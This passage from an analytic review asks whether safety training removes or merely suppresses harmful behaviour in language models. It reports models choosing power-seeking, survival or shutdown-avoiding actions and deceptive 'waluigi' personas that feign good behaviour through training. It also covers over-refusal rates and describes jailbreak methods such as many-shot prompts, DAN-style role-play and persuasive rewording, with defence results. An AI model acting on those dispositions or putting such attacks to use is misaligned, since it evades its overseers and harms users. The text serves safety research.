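Removing the discussion reduced the misaligned choices by between a third and almost a half. The remaining ones could come from other text, since people in novels and history books also seek power and try to survive. Some of the 31% may also reflect small models' confusion rather than any disposition, because a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The team had written the added stories to match the article questions, but the improvement was just as large on the textbook questions, which had no matching stories.

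The models made these choices without a prompt full of harmful examples, so the experiment measures how common a disposition is at the start, not how easily examples bring it out. The team found that its changes to pretraining did not protect models from emergent misalignment after later fine-tuning. A disposition that is rare at the start may therefore still be easy to bring back or teach.

### A separate answer for each kind of behavior

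A prompt can teach a model facts that it contains, but when the examples leave the facts out, revival better explains the model's knowledge. The 16-example test shows that worked answers can't replace missing biology knowledge, and the mixed-topic prompts got answers about a subject the examples had left out. How much real knowledge comes back is still uncertain, because the judge in the mixed-topic test didn't grade accuracy and the HarmBench repeat counted a clear attempt as a success.

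The examples probably revive willingness too, though the evidence is less direct. A model that answers harmless questions already has everything it needs to comply with harmful ones, apart from knowledge, and examples on unrelated topics can be enough to make it do so. The data fit equally well with the model having newly learned the rule "answer everything here", but the distinction makes little practical difference because the rule adds no ability that the model lacked. Developers can't filter ordinary helpfulness out of the training data, so defenses have to rely on the model's ability to recognize harm and act on it.

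For dispositions, there is no single answer. On susceptible models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the behavior spreads from reckless financial advice to unrelated personal questions, which looks like the return of a character the model could already write. The personality scores could be only a learned answer pattern, and they shouldn't count as evidence of hidden malevolence until someone checks them with open-ended questions.

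The released models from *Alignment Pretraining* would allow a direct test. Their context window of about 16,000 tokens fits a long series of short yes/no items. Researchers could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same misaligned examples and plot how often each gives misaligned answers as the number of examples grows. If the examples revive a disposition learned from stories about AI, the filtered model should need many more examples to reach the same rate, or level off at a lower one. If they teach an answer pattern, the two curves should soon meet.

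## How well defenses hold, and what they leave in place

A developer can defend a model by changing the prompt before it reaches the model, training the model further, or checking the answer before the user sees it. Each method can bring the measured rate of harmful answers close to zero, but only training could remove a behavior from the model, because the other two methods leave its weights unchanged.

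### Changing the prompt

Anil and colleagues tried two prompt-based defenses on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023. One put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, before the attack. The other put a warning about possible tricks before the attack and a short reminder after the final question. Without a defense, an attack with 205 examples got harmful answers to 61% of questions about deception. The refusal examples lowered this only to 54%, while the warning and reminder lowered it to 2%.

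A developer could add more refusals as attacks get longer, but Anil and colleagues consider this impractical. They left the side effects of the warnings to later work, though a model that expects a trick might also refuse innocent questions.

The two defenses differed in content and position, since only the warnings put anything after the question. Position matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues, who had traced the activation shifts that many-shot prompts cause in Llama and Qwen, tested a defense that adds one fixed example of a refusal to every prompt. The table shows how often many-shot prompts succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B with this defense and some others.

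| Defense | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| One refusal example at the start | 58.0% |
| One refusal example in the middle | 42.5% |
| One refusal example after the request | 4.2% |
| Ten refusal examples | 55.0% |
| Safety training on long conversations (two methods) | 25.0% and 28.0% |

One refusal after the request was far more effective than ten examples in the older defense. It lowered the rate from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Llama, the rate stayed at about 4% or below with up to 256 harmful examples in the prompt.

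The defense did little harm to ordinary use. Llama's average score on seven tests of ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6, and it wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless requests in one test set, up from 9.0%. One of the two training methods raised that refusal rate to 28.0%. Qwen2.5 7B worsened the most in relative terms, with wrongful refusals on another test set doubling, though only from 1.6% to 3.2%.

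These results need independent replication. In the paper's main table, 63.5% is the result with 32 examples, but in the text it is the result with 64. With the defense, two multi-turn attacks also had a 0.0% success rate in all 16 combinations of attack, model and test set, including one where the attack had succeeded every time against undefended GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues' explanation of why the defense works is doubtful. They argue that the refusal shifts the harmful request's activation back toward the region for harmful prompts. But in these models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so text after the request can't change the activations at the request. Their formula also adds the examples' effects regardless of order, which would make position irrelevant.

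A simpler explanation is that the added example ends in a refusal just before the model starts to answer. Qi and colleagues found that even base models mostly keep refusing once a reply has opened with a refusal, and a refusal just before the reply may have a similar effect.

Whatever the explanation, this defense can only suppress harmful answers, because it adds text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claude 2.0 answered 61% of the questions harmfully without the added text and 2% with it. The protection therefore depends on whoever runs the model adding the text every time, and a user who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

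### Training against the attack

A change to the weights stays with the model and could in principle remove a behavior. Targeted training by Anil and colleagues raised the many-shot curve but did not flatten it. Ackerman and Panickssery got a more encouraging result with Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with an appropriate reply. Half of these attacks used invented speaker labels instead of the real ones, to prepare the model for a second defense in which the company running it deletes the real labels from user input. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles, included to preserve the model's conversational skill and in-context learning.

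With the longest attacks, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate replies to 96–100% on all four test sets, including the insult task, where the original model had almost always complied. Two of the sets contained harmful questions from sources absent from the training data, so the model had learned to refuse more than the questions it was trained on. After fine-tuning, adding examples to the prompt also raised the likelihood of a harmful answer much less, and on three of the sets it no longer raised it.

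Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the earlier training failed because they included invented labels. Without these, their model didn't generalize beyond its training data. But the test lengths may also explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested on attacks up to three times as long as any in training. So the newer result doesn't show that the protection extends to attacks longer than those in training.

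The researchers' own projection suggests that the defense may not hold against longer prompts. On the fourth test set, the fine-tuned model still trended toward harmful answers as the number of examples grew. They estimate that it would begin to produce them at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length they could test, but many current models accept far longer prompts. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates well beyond the data. Fine-tuning on longer attacks might also increase the number of examples needed.

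Fine-tuning impaired ordinary use only modestly. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before, did equally well on a task it could learn only from examples in the prompt, and scored about the same on a standard test of conversation. When two judge models compared replies in long everyday chats, however, they chose the original model's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's about 20% of the time. The team attributes this to style, since the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists.

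They also tried training the model to predict the harmful replies inside the attack as well as the good reply at the end, to help it distinguish the real assistant from the other speakers. This flattened the curve very well, but they abandoned it because the model might also have learned the harmful behavior. Steering the model's activations to mark who was speaking didn't work, because the steering was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt normal processing.

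None of these results show that the defenses removed the harmful behavior. A flat curve means the model no longer treats harmful examples as a reason to answer harmfully, but it can learn this and still keep all the knowledge and skill needed to give a harmful answer. To argue that the behavior is gone, researchers would have to show that it also stays absent under unrelated jailbreaks and after retraining. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that anyone with an open model's weights can undo safety fine-tuning.

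Activation capping, which limits how far a model moves from the Assistant persona, also leaves the weights unchanged, so it too can only suppress.

### Filters outside the model

The last kind of defense leaves the model unchanged and checks the text going in or coming out. A classifier, usually a second, smaller model, labels exchanges as harmful or harmless, and the system blocks those labeled harmful. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

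Filters have an advantage against persona prompts. A role-play request can change the character the main model plays, but a filter that checks the answer can still detect instructions for a weapon, whichever character gives them.

Defenses can also fail. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's filters on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. One automated attack got 92 to 100% of the prompts through.

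Even a perfect filter would say nothing about what the model behind it has kept. What reaches the user depends on two probabilities:

$$P(\text{user gets harmful answer}) = P(\text{model writes it}) \times P(\text{filter misses it} \mid \text{model writes it})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a many-shot prompt makes a model write harmful answers 40% of the time, and that a filter misses 1% of them. The user then gets a harmful answer 0.4% of the time, the same rate as from an unfiltered model that writes harmful answers 0.4% of the time. A tester who sees only what reaches the user can't tell these models apart, although without its filter the first would give harmful answers 100 times as often as the second.

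According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Approved organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mythos may answer a request that Fable blocks, so the block doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

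Those safeguards also cover only some of the behavior that personas and examples can bring back. They address cybersecurity and biology, so a model's tendency toward insults, sycophancy and contempt for the user depends mostly on its own training.

### How recent models stand

The most detailed outside test of recent models is Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

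| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting guided by the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The six kinds of fixed template included DAN-style role-play, prompts with a few harmful examples, and several kinds of encoding. Franco reports only their combined results, but each kind made up a sixth of the attempts, so it is possible to calculate an upper limit for role-play. Even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 came from role-play, it worked at most 1.0% of the time, and the limit for Fable 5 is 0.2%. In 2023, the best jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected got GPT-4 to answer nearly every question. The two studies used different questions and judges, but copying a well-known rule-free character from the internet evidently no longer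 works on these models.

Role-play remains a risk, however. The persuasive rewordings in the second row could also use role-play, fitted to the particular request, and they succeeded far more often than the templates. This is closer to the tailored personas that Shah and colleagues had GPT-4 write. The templates probably became less effective largely because developers can train against a prompt that everyone has seen.

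A newer model was not always safer. Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable to persuasion than Fable 5, and on requests about psychological manipulation the two attacks in the lower rows together succeeded 45.6% of the time. It did better than Fable 5 on child safety under repeated rewriting, where the attack success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The size of these changes is uncertain because Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1. Rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacker would show how much that mattered.

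Fable 5's low attack success rates may partly reflect its empty replies. It returned text for only 56.1% of the persuasion and rewriting attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, repeated rewriting succeeded about equally often on both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty reply could come from the model or from a filter in front of it, so part of Fable 5's advantage may not come from its training. Persuasion still succeeded less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8 among the attempts that got a reply.

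Franco read a sample of the answers Fable 5.1 gave under persuasion. About a fifth opened by declining or with a cautious, educational tone, then gave the harmful answer requested. A judge that reads only the first lines of a reply would therefore undercount successful attacks.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even over longer interactions. This compares two of its own models and doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed. In discussing how well the model's good behavior generalizes, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. For the same reason, a list of failed jailbreaks doesn't establish that the suppressed behavior is gone.

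System prompts can still weaken trained honesty in at least one recent model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt instructs it to make knowingly false statements.

In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found that GPT-5.4 completely resisted harmful examples when they were plain but not when the same content took another form. Training had evidently taught the model to resist a familiar kind of prompt, but an unfamiliar kind could still bring the behavior back, as mismatched generalization predicts. The 0% score on plain examples alone would have suggested that training had removed the behavior.

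There is less evidence on very long prompts. Franco's templates used a few examples, whereas the original many-shot attack used hundreds, and a model that resists the short version might still fail against the long one. None of these tests covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Given what happened between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, these models may not be more robust just because they are newer.

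When a jailbreak gets a strong model to comply, the user gets most of what the model can do. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score on five science tests by an average of 33.1%, but lowered the score of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at full effort, by only 7.7%. We would expect such a small loss if safety training had suppressed the model's willingness to help and left its ability intact.

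The evidence for suppression is indirect, because the models could also answer these test questions without a jailbreak. The study therefore measured how much damage the jailbreaks did, and it couldn't show whether safety training had erased a particular dangerous fact. To test that, researchers would have to compare the released model with a version that had no safety training, and see how accurately each answers the questions that the released model refuses.

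## The Waluigi conjecture: does training a character make its opposite easy to summon?

Most of the evidence so far suggests that safety training leaves unwanted behavior in the model but makes it less likely. The more pessimistic Waluigi conjecture comes from Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a March 2023 essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. Nardo writes that once developers have trained a model to have some desirable property, "it's easier to elicit the chatbot into satisfying the exact opposite". A model trained to be polite, for example, should become easier to make rude.

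The name comes from Nintendo's Mario games, in which the hero Luigi has an evil counterpart called Waluigi. In the essay, a luigi is a character that has the trained trait, and a waluigi is one that pretends to have it but has the opposite trait.

Nardo's main example is a chatbot called Bob. The prompt opens with a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees, criticizes France and declares that a full English breakfast is the only breakfast for a patriot. The user then asks Bob questions.

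Bob may simply dislike croissants. But someone who read this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob lives under a tyranny that polices what people eat for breakfast, and that he secretly loves croissants but tells the authorities what they want to hear. Both versions of Bob would say the same lines, so the dialogue fits either one. If a language model simulates speakers, it should give some weight to each, and the next reply could come from the secret croissant lover. Nardo also suspects, separately, that conversations tend to shift to the waluigi and stay there.

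### What "easier" could mean

Taken literally, the conjecture is that training a character makes its opposite easier to summon than it was before training. For plain requests, the evidence is against this. In tests by Latif and colleagues, the finished Olmo 3 assistant gave far fewer unsafe answers than its base model. One commenter on the essay called its framing bizarre for this reason, arguing that training ChatGPT to be nice had made mean replies harder to get, and that people noticed the remaining ones more because they had become rare.

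A narrower version of the conjecture could still be true, in which a trained model adopts the opposite character more readily than a base model does when the prompt is written specifically to elicit that character. Nardo's arguments are best read as a case for this version.

The arguments also need to carry over from prompts to training. Bob's character comes entirely from a prompt, which the model treats as evidence about the text it is continuing. Training changes the weights, which changes how the model responds to such evidence. An argument that works for Bob may therefore fail for an assistant that has been through months of development.

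### Rules appear where people break them

People often write down a rule because someone has broken it or seems likely to. Nardo gives the example of a forum that bans discussion of pink elephants. A visitor who reads the ban will expect to find such discussions there. Likewise, a country with a law against motorbike gangs probably has motorbike gangs. A language model can learn from such text that rules and violations occur together, then apply the pattern to rules it has never seen. If so, telling a character never to do something makes the model more likely to write the character doing it.

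The premise is often true, but a probability can rise and still be low. Suppose pink elephants come up in one message in 100,000 on a forum with no rule about them, and in one in 1,000 on a forum that bans them. The ban is a sign that the topic is 100 times as likely to come up, but 999 in 1,000 messages on that forum still don't mention it.

The pattern also varies by setting. Trolls break some rules for fun, but few people do this on a forum for programming questions or financial advice. Some people break unjust rules at great risk to themselves, like those who hid Jews during the Holocaust, but open resistance is rare under the most powerful tyrannies. A model that predicts text well has to learn these differences too.

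The bigger problem with applying this argument to safety training is that developers mostly teach a rule by training the model on thousands of conversations in which the assistant follows it, rather than by stating it. Those conversations show the rule without the violation, so they should weaken the association between the two for assistants, even if they often appear together on forums. The argument therefore applies better to a system prompt with a long list of prohibitions than to training.

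### A trait takes more information than its sign

Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number for how strongly the character has the trait or its opposite. In a rough profile of ChatGPT, politeness gets +0.8, smartness +0.3, deceit −0.2 and racism −0.7. Specifying a complicated concept such as politeness from scratch would take a great deal of information, but specifying its sign takes as little as one bit. Once developers have done the work of locating a polite assistant among all the possible characters, by training or by prompting, anyone who wants the opposite only has to flip the signs.

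The essay first puts this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Nardo then suggests that a measure based on the model's own prior *P* is closer to what happens inside a language model. The complexity of a character *c*, in bits, is

$$S(c) = -\log_2 P(c)$$

A character with a prior of one in eight costs 3 bits, and one with a prior of one in a million costs about 20. Each additional bit halves the probability. Once the luigi *l* is in place, the waluigi *w* costs

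$$S(w \mid l) = -\log_2 P(w \mid l)$$

where *P*(*w* | *l*) is the weight of the waluigi after the prompt or training has called for the luigi. On this measure, Nardo's argument is that *S*(*w* | *l*) is much smaller than *S*(*w*).

Bob is a good test case. Suppose his opening lines fit a sincere croissant hater and a secret croissant lover equally well and fit nobody else, with priors invented for this example.

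| Character | Before the prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere croissant hater | 1 in 10,000 (13.3 bits) | 10 in 11 (0.1 bits) |
| Secret croissant lover | 1 in 100,000 (16.6 bits) | 1 in 11 (3.5 bits) |

With the prompt, the waluigi takes about 13 fewer bits to specify, as Nardo's argument requires. But so does the luigi, which is still ten times as likely. Both became easier to specify because the prompt ruled out all the characters who would never have said such things about croissants. This effect matters to anyone who builds a chatbot from a prompt, but it doesn't favor the opposite over the intended character.

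Flipping a trait's sign can also be ambiguous, because many traits have several opposites. The opposite of a Christian preacher could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. The opposite of a therapist could be a client, or someone who secretly damages a client's mental health. Other traits, such as speaking English, have no obvious opposite.

A user also rarely wants to reverse a whole character. Reversing every trait in ChatGPT's profile would make it stupid as well as rude. Five traits can be kept or reversed in 32 combinations, so specifying one can take 5 bits, compared with 1 bit for reversing them all. Nardo calls DAN, the rule-free persona from 2023, the perfect waluigi to ChatGPT's training. But a commenter points out that DAN was still friendly and informative and mainly lacked the filtering. Shen and colleagues reported very low toxicity scores for DAN, which is consistent with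 the commenter's description.

Another commenter objects that complexity depends on the code used for the description, and a language model's code is made of tokens. Calling up Captain Picard from *Star Trek* takes two tokens and making him evil takes one more, so the sign (good or evil) accounts for a third of the description. In other prompts it accounts for more than half. Token counts are only a rough guide to probability, because some tokens are far more predictable than others. Still, the example is a problem for Nardo's argument, because two tokens are enough only because the model learned about Picard in pretraining, so nobody had to do a difficult search that a later user could exploit.

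Training a model to have a simple trait like kindness can't make the opposite trait much easier to summon. A base model can already write a kind or an unkind character on request, because it learned both words before any safety training. The Waluigi conjecture is stronger for an elaborate character that pretraining text hardly contains.

### Adding the cost of getting past the training

Nardo's inequality leaves out a cost. In a trained model, a user has to overcome the training as well as specify the opposite. If overcoming it costs *J* bits, training makes the waluigi easier to summon only when

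$$J + S(w \mid l) < S(w)$$

Training that made a kind of character 1,000 times less likely would add about 10 bits. The other figures in this table are invented.

| | Unkind speaker | Rebel against one company's detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the base model, *S*(*w*) | 4 bits | 25 bits |
| Cost of overcoming training, *J* | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Cost of specifying the opposite, *S*(*w* \| *l*) | 1 bit | 3 bits |
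| Total cost after training | 11 bits | 13 bits |

Training makes the unkind speaker harder to summon and the rebel easier. This seems right for the rebel, because a model can hardly play an enemy of particular rules until it has learned them. But someone who only wants an unkind or harmful answer doesn't need the rebel. Getting that answer would have taken 4 bits with the base model, and it takes at least 11 with the trained model.

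How likely the model is to play the opposite character is also separate from how well it plays it. A model has to recognize unfriendly replies to avoid them, and one commenter finds it intuitive that learning a behavior also makes its opposite easier to demonstrate. Another replied that fine-tuning is so much shorter than pretraining that it may only redirect a model that already understood both. Human feedback also usually compares a response that has more of the desired trait with one that has less, so it doesn't push the model toward the opposite. Yi and colleagues found that leading models played villains poorly, which doesn't support Nardo's view either.

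### Heroes come with villains

The last of Nardo's three arguments is about plots. Most stories have an antagonist, who often reverses the hero's traits. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, show compassion and want a family. A viewer can predict that someone like Cruella De Vil, who is cruel to dogs and wants their fur, will appear. A model trained on a huge number of stories can predict this too, so describing a good character should make a bad one more likely.

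This argument predicts a villain, but not necessarily in the assistant's role. Cruella is a separate character from Roger, and he never turns into her. In a conversation with an assistant, the user could just as well be the villain. The conjecture depends on a more specific plot, in which a trusted character turns out to have been false all along. Such twists are common enough for a model to have learned them, but they are rarer than villains. A better hero doesn't always come with a worse villain, either, since many children's stories have a very good hero and hardly any evil.

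A model also has to infer what kind of text it is continuing. One commenter argues that this matters more than the choice between luigi and waluigi, because transcripts of a user talking to an AI assistant are their own genre, and assistants in that genre don't turn out to be secretly rebellious. Another commenter expected the tendency to collapse into a waluigi either not to exist or to mostly disappear as models were trained on more conversations with helpful assistants. Models in early 2023 were trained on few of these conversations and had to infer from other text how an assistant behaves.

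Later evidence partly supports that commenter. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding stories of well-behaved AI to the training data made misaligned choices much rarer. This also supports Nardo's premise that models take their idea of an AI partly from stories, but it means the villain isn't inevitable, because developers can change the stories.

### Whether feedback rewards a good pretender

Nardo extends the conjecture to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A waluigi that pretends well gives the same answers as the luigi, so evaluators score them equally and training favors both. Nardo concludes that this training can't eliminate deceptive characters and may make chatbots worse.

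How much training suppresses a waluigi depends largely on how well it pretends to be the luigi. A commenter points out that a waluigi gets a low score whenever it slips during training, so training reduces the weight of waluigis roughly in proportion to how often they slip. Suppose a waluigi slips in 1% of its answers and training treats 500 good answers as evidence about which character is speaking. The chance of no slip in 500 answers is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, so this waluigi's weight falls about 150-fold relative to the luigi's.

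Training doesn't reduce a perfect pretender's weight relative to the luigi's. Suppose the luigi starts with a weight of 1% and the perfect pretender with 0.01%, and training eliminates every other character. The pretender's weight rises about a hundredfold, to about 1%. Under these assumptions, Nardo is right that training makes the deceptive character more likely.

The assumptions are the weak point because they put a perfect pretender in the model from the start. Another commenter asked how training would strengthen such a character relative to the luigi. A character that never affects the model's output during training gets no feedback of its own. It would also need a trigger that training never included, or nobody would ever see it. If a prompt with such a trigger brings out bad behavior, mismatched generalization explains the result just as well, without assuming any pretense.

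In the most concrete mechanism proposed in the comments, which doesn't involve a character, part of a network might produce good behavior when some internal value is positive and the reverse when it is negative. If the value is always positive during training, feedback would strengthen this part of the network without correcting its response to negative values. The commenter who proposed this had found parts of this mechanism in small systems, including neurons in the smallest GPT-2 model that normally take only slightly negative values but become positive with the right prompt. In another of the commenter's tests, a simple control program became incompetent when one of its inputs went far outside the training range. As a reply noted, incompetence is not the opposite of competence, and a true waluigi would have to be skilled at the wrong thing.

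Nardo also cites experiments by Perez and colleagues, in which models with more of this training were more likely to express worrying preferences, such as avoiding shutdown. But a commenter noted that the same training also made models more agreeable and lowered their scores for psychopathy and narcissism. Together, these results don't look like a general reversal of the traits developers were training.

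### A theorem about strengthening one persona

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give the conjecture a mathematical form. They treat a model as a weighted pool of personas. Persona *i* gives outcome *o* the probability *P*<sub>i</sub>(*o*) and has the weight β<sub>i</sub>, and the model as a whole gives

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

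The weights add up to 1, and *Z* scales the probabilities so that they do too. The simulation account described earlier averages the personas' probabilities. This formula multiplies them, so a single persona can make an outcome very unlikely by giving it a probability near zero. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, which is convenient because the last step of a language model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1.

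Each persona has a profile *v*<sub>i</sub>, which records how much it favors each outcome compared with its average:

$$v_i(o) = \log P_i(o) - \sum_{o'} P(o') \log P_i(o')$$

The inner product of two profiles measures how far the personas agree:

$$\langle v_i, v_j \rangle = \sum_o P(o)\, v_i(o)\, v_j(o)$$

The inner product of two personas' profiles is positive if the personas tend to favor the same outcomes and negative if they tend to favor opposite ones. The norm ‖*v*<sub>i</sub>‖, the square root of a profile's inner product with itself, measures how strong the persona's preferences are.

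When the weights change by small amounts Δβ<sub>i</sub>, the log probability of each outcome changes by about

$$\Delta L(o) \approx \sum_i \Delta\beta_i\, v_i(o)$$

Now suppose that developers raise the weight of a luigi *H* by δ but keep the model's overall behavior nearly fixed, so that the norm of Δ*L* is at most ε. Raising the luigi alone would change behavior by δ‖*v*<sub>H</sub>‖. If that is more than ε, some other change has to offset part of it. Lee and colleagues prove that if a waluigi *W* is the only persona opposed to the luigi, and no persona on the luigi's side loses weight, then

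$$\Delta\beta_W \geq \frac{\delta \lVert v_H \rVert^2 - \varepsilon \lVert v_H \rVert}{|\langle v_W, v_H \rangle|}$$

apart from an error term that shrinks quickly for small changes.

Suppose the luigi has a norm of 1, its weight rises by δ = 0.1, and its inner product with the waluigi is −0.8. If ε is 0.02, the waluigi's weight must rise by at least (0.1 − 0.02)/0.8 = 0.1, as much as the luigi's. If ε is 0.1, the bound is zero. Behavior may then change by as much as the luigi's increase changes it, so the waluigi doesn't have to offset any of that change.

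The weights must still add up to 1, so if the luigi and the waluigi each gain 0.1, other personas must lose a total of 0.2. But the theorem counts every persona with an inner product of zero or more as being on the luigi's side, and its simple version requires that none of those lose weight. Read literally, its conditions contradict each other whenever the bound is positive, because no persona is left that could lose weight. The proof still works if the personas that lose weight have an inner product of exactly zero, since their loss doesn't shift behavior toward or away from the luigi.

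The table compares that case with one in which a friendly persona falls instead. The friendly persona has the same preferences as the luigi, but they are four-fifths as strong.

| Persona | Inner product with luigi | Neutral persona falls | Friendly persona falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luigi | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Waluigi | −0.8 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Friendly | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Net shift toward the luigi | | 0.02 | 0.02 |

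Both sets of changes keep behavior within the limit of 0.02. In the last column, one helpful persona replaces a similar one, and the waluigi gains nothing. The general form of the theorem accounts for this by subtracting the losses of friendly personas from the bound.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless conclude that strengthening a luigi while staying close to the original behavior must add weight to an opposed persona. That conclusion is too strong, because a model trained on internet text presumably has many overlapping helpful personas, and shifting weight from one of them to another seems at least as natural as adding weight to an opposed one.

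### Whether safety training keeps behavior nearly fixed

The theorem also needs overall behavior to stay almost the same. Lee and colleagues justify this partly by the penalty that developers often add to keep a model close to a reference version. The penalty usually limits the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For small changes, they show that

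$$\text{KL}(P' \parallel P) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert \Delta L \rVert^2$$

where *P*′ is the model after the change. The limit of ε = 0.02 in the example therefore corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.0002.

Real safety training can change behavior far more than that. Latif and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning cut Olmo 3's unsafe answers on one test from 39.0% to 3.0%. Even if we ignore everything about the answers except whether they were unsafe, the divergence is

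$$0.03 \ln\frac{0.03}{0.39} + 0.97 \ln\frac{0.97}{0.61} \approx 0.37$$

The divergence between the full distributions of answers is at least this large, which is over 1,800 times the limit in the example and corresponds to an ε of about 0.86. The bound could still be positive if the luigi's preferences were strong enough, but an approximation for small changes is unreliable at that size.

The theorem's conditions may be closer to being met in reinforcement learning with a strict penalty, and on requests that safety training isn't meant to affect, such as ordinary coding questions. But safety training is meant to change behavior on harmful requests.

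The other justification is that the personas can form a stable coalition. In the theory, a persona benefits from a pool if the pool's outcomes score better under the persona's own log probabilities than the outcomes the persona would produce alone. Lee and colleagues prove that if every persona in some pool benefits, then after any small enough change to the model, it can still be split into personas that all benefit. This guarantees that a safe range of changes exists, but not that training stays within that range or that a real model has such a coalition.

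Even when all the conditions hold, giving the waluigi more weight doesn't necessarily make it easier to summon. The theorem assumes that the model's output hardly changes, so harmful outcomes stay about as rare as before. It also describes the model at a single point in a text, while the conjecture is about what happens when a user then adds a hostile prompt. Such a prompt could plausibly cancel the luigi's extra weight and leave the waluigi's, which would make the waluigi easier to summon, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

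Lee and colleagues present their analysis as a theoretical baseline and use "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of a probability model. A component need not make sense to a human or match any identifiable circuit in a trained network. They also prove that any distribution can be split into any number of different personas from two up, so the mathematics alone can't determine which personas a model has. Nardo had acknowledged a similar difficulty in the comments on the 2023 essay, writing that without a way to choose among the possible splits, the theory that models simulate characters is "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". Applying the theorem to a real assistant would require independent evidence of which personas it contains.

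### Bringing out the waluigi in order to suppress it

Lee and colleagues use their framework to argue that developers can reduce misbehavior more by deliberately bringing out the waluigi and then suppressing it than by strengthening the luigi alone.

Let *A* be the set of harmful outcomes, and let *g*<sub>A</sub> be the function that equals 1 − *P*(*A*) for harmful outcomes and −*P*(*A*) for all others. A developer who can only reweight existing personas can only make changes that are combinations of their profiles. Under the limit ε, the largest possible reduction in the probability of harm is approximately

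$$\varepsilon \, \lVert \text{Proj}_S \, g_A \rVert$$

where Proj<sub>S</sub> *g*<sub>A</sub> is the part of *g*<sub>A</sub> that those combinations can reproduce. A new persona adds to the possible combinations, so it can make this part larger.

Suppose 20% of outcomes are harmful, which gives *g*<sub>A</sub> a norm of 0.4. If the existing personas can reproduce a part with norm 0.24, and a new waluigi adds a perpendicular part with norm 0.32, their combined norm is √(0.24² + 0.32²) = 0.4. With ε = 0.02, the largest possible reduction in harmful outcomes rises from 0.48 to 0.8 percentage points.

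The proof in the appendix requires that the waluigi's profile not already be a combination of the existing ones, a condition the theorem in the main text leaves out. If the hostile character is already among the model's personas, bringing it out adds nothing. Yet the theorem about strengthening a luigi assumes the waluigi is one of those personas. The warning that a waluigi will gain weight and the advice to bring one out therefore apply to different situations. If a developer thinks pretraining already supplied the hostile character, this result gives them no reason to train the model to behave badly first. The limit also covers only the net change from the original model, so the comparison ignores the cost and risk of creating the new persona.

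*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that asking a model for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can make the trait less common later, when the request is absent. In a toy experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on replies in capitalized Spanish. By requesting one of the two traits during training, they got it to write either Spanish without the capitals or English with them. They suspect that a model learns only what it doesn't already predict, and that requesting a trait makes the model predict it. The method sounds similar to Lee and colleagues' proposal, but it keeps the model from learning the trait, whereas they propose creating a persona and then suppressing it.

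## Does a conversation drift to the opposite character and stay there?

Besides its main conjecture about training, Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* calls waluigis "attractor states" of the model, meaning states that it tends to move into and then stay in. If Nardo is right, a long enough conversation with an assistant ends with the model playing the assistant's opposite.

### Many good acts against one bad one

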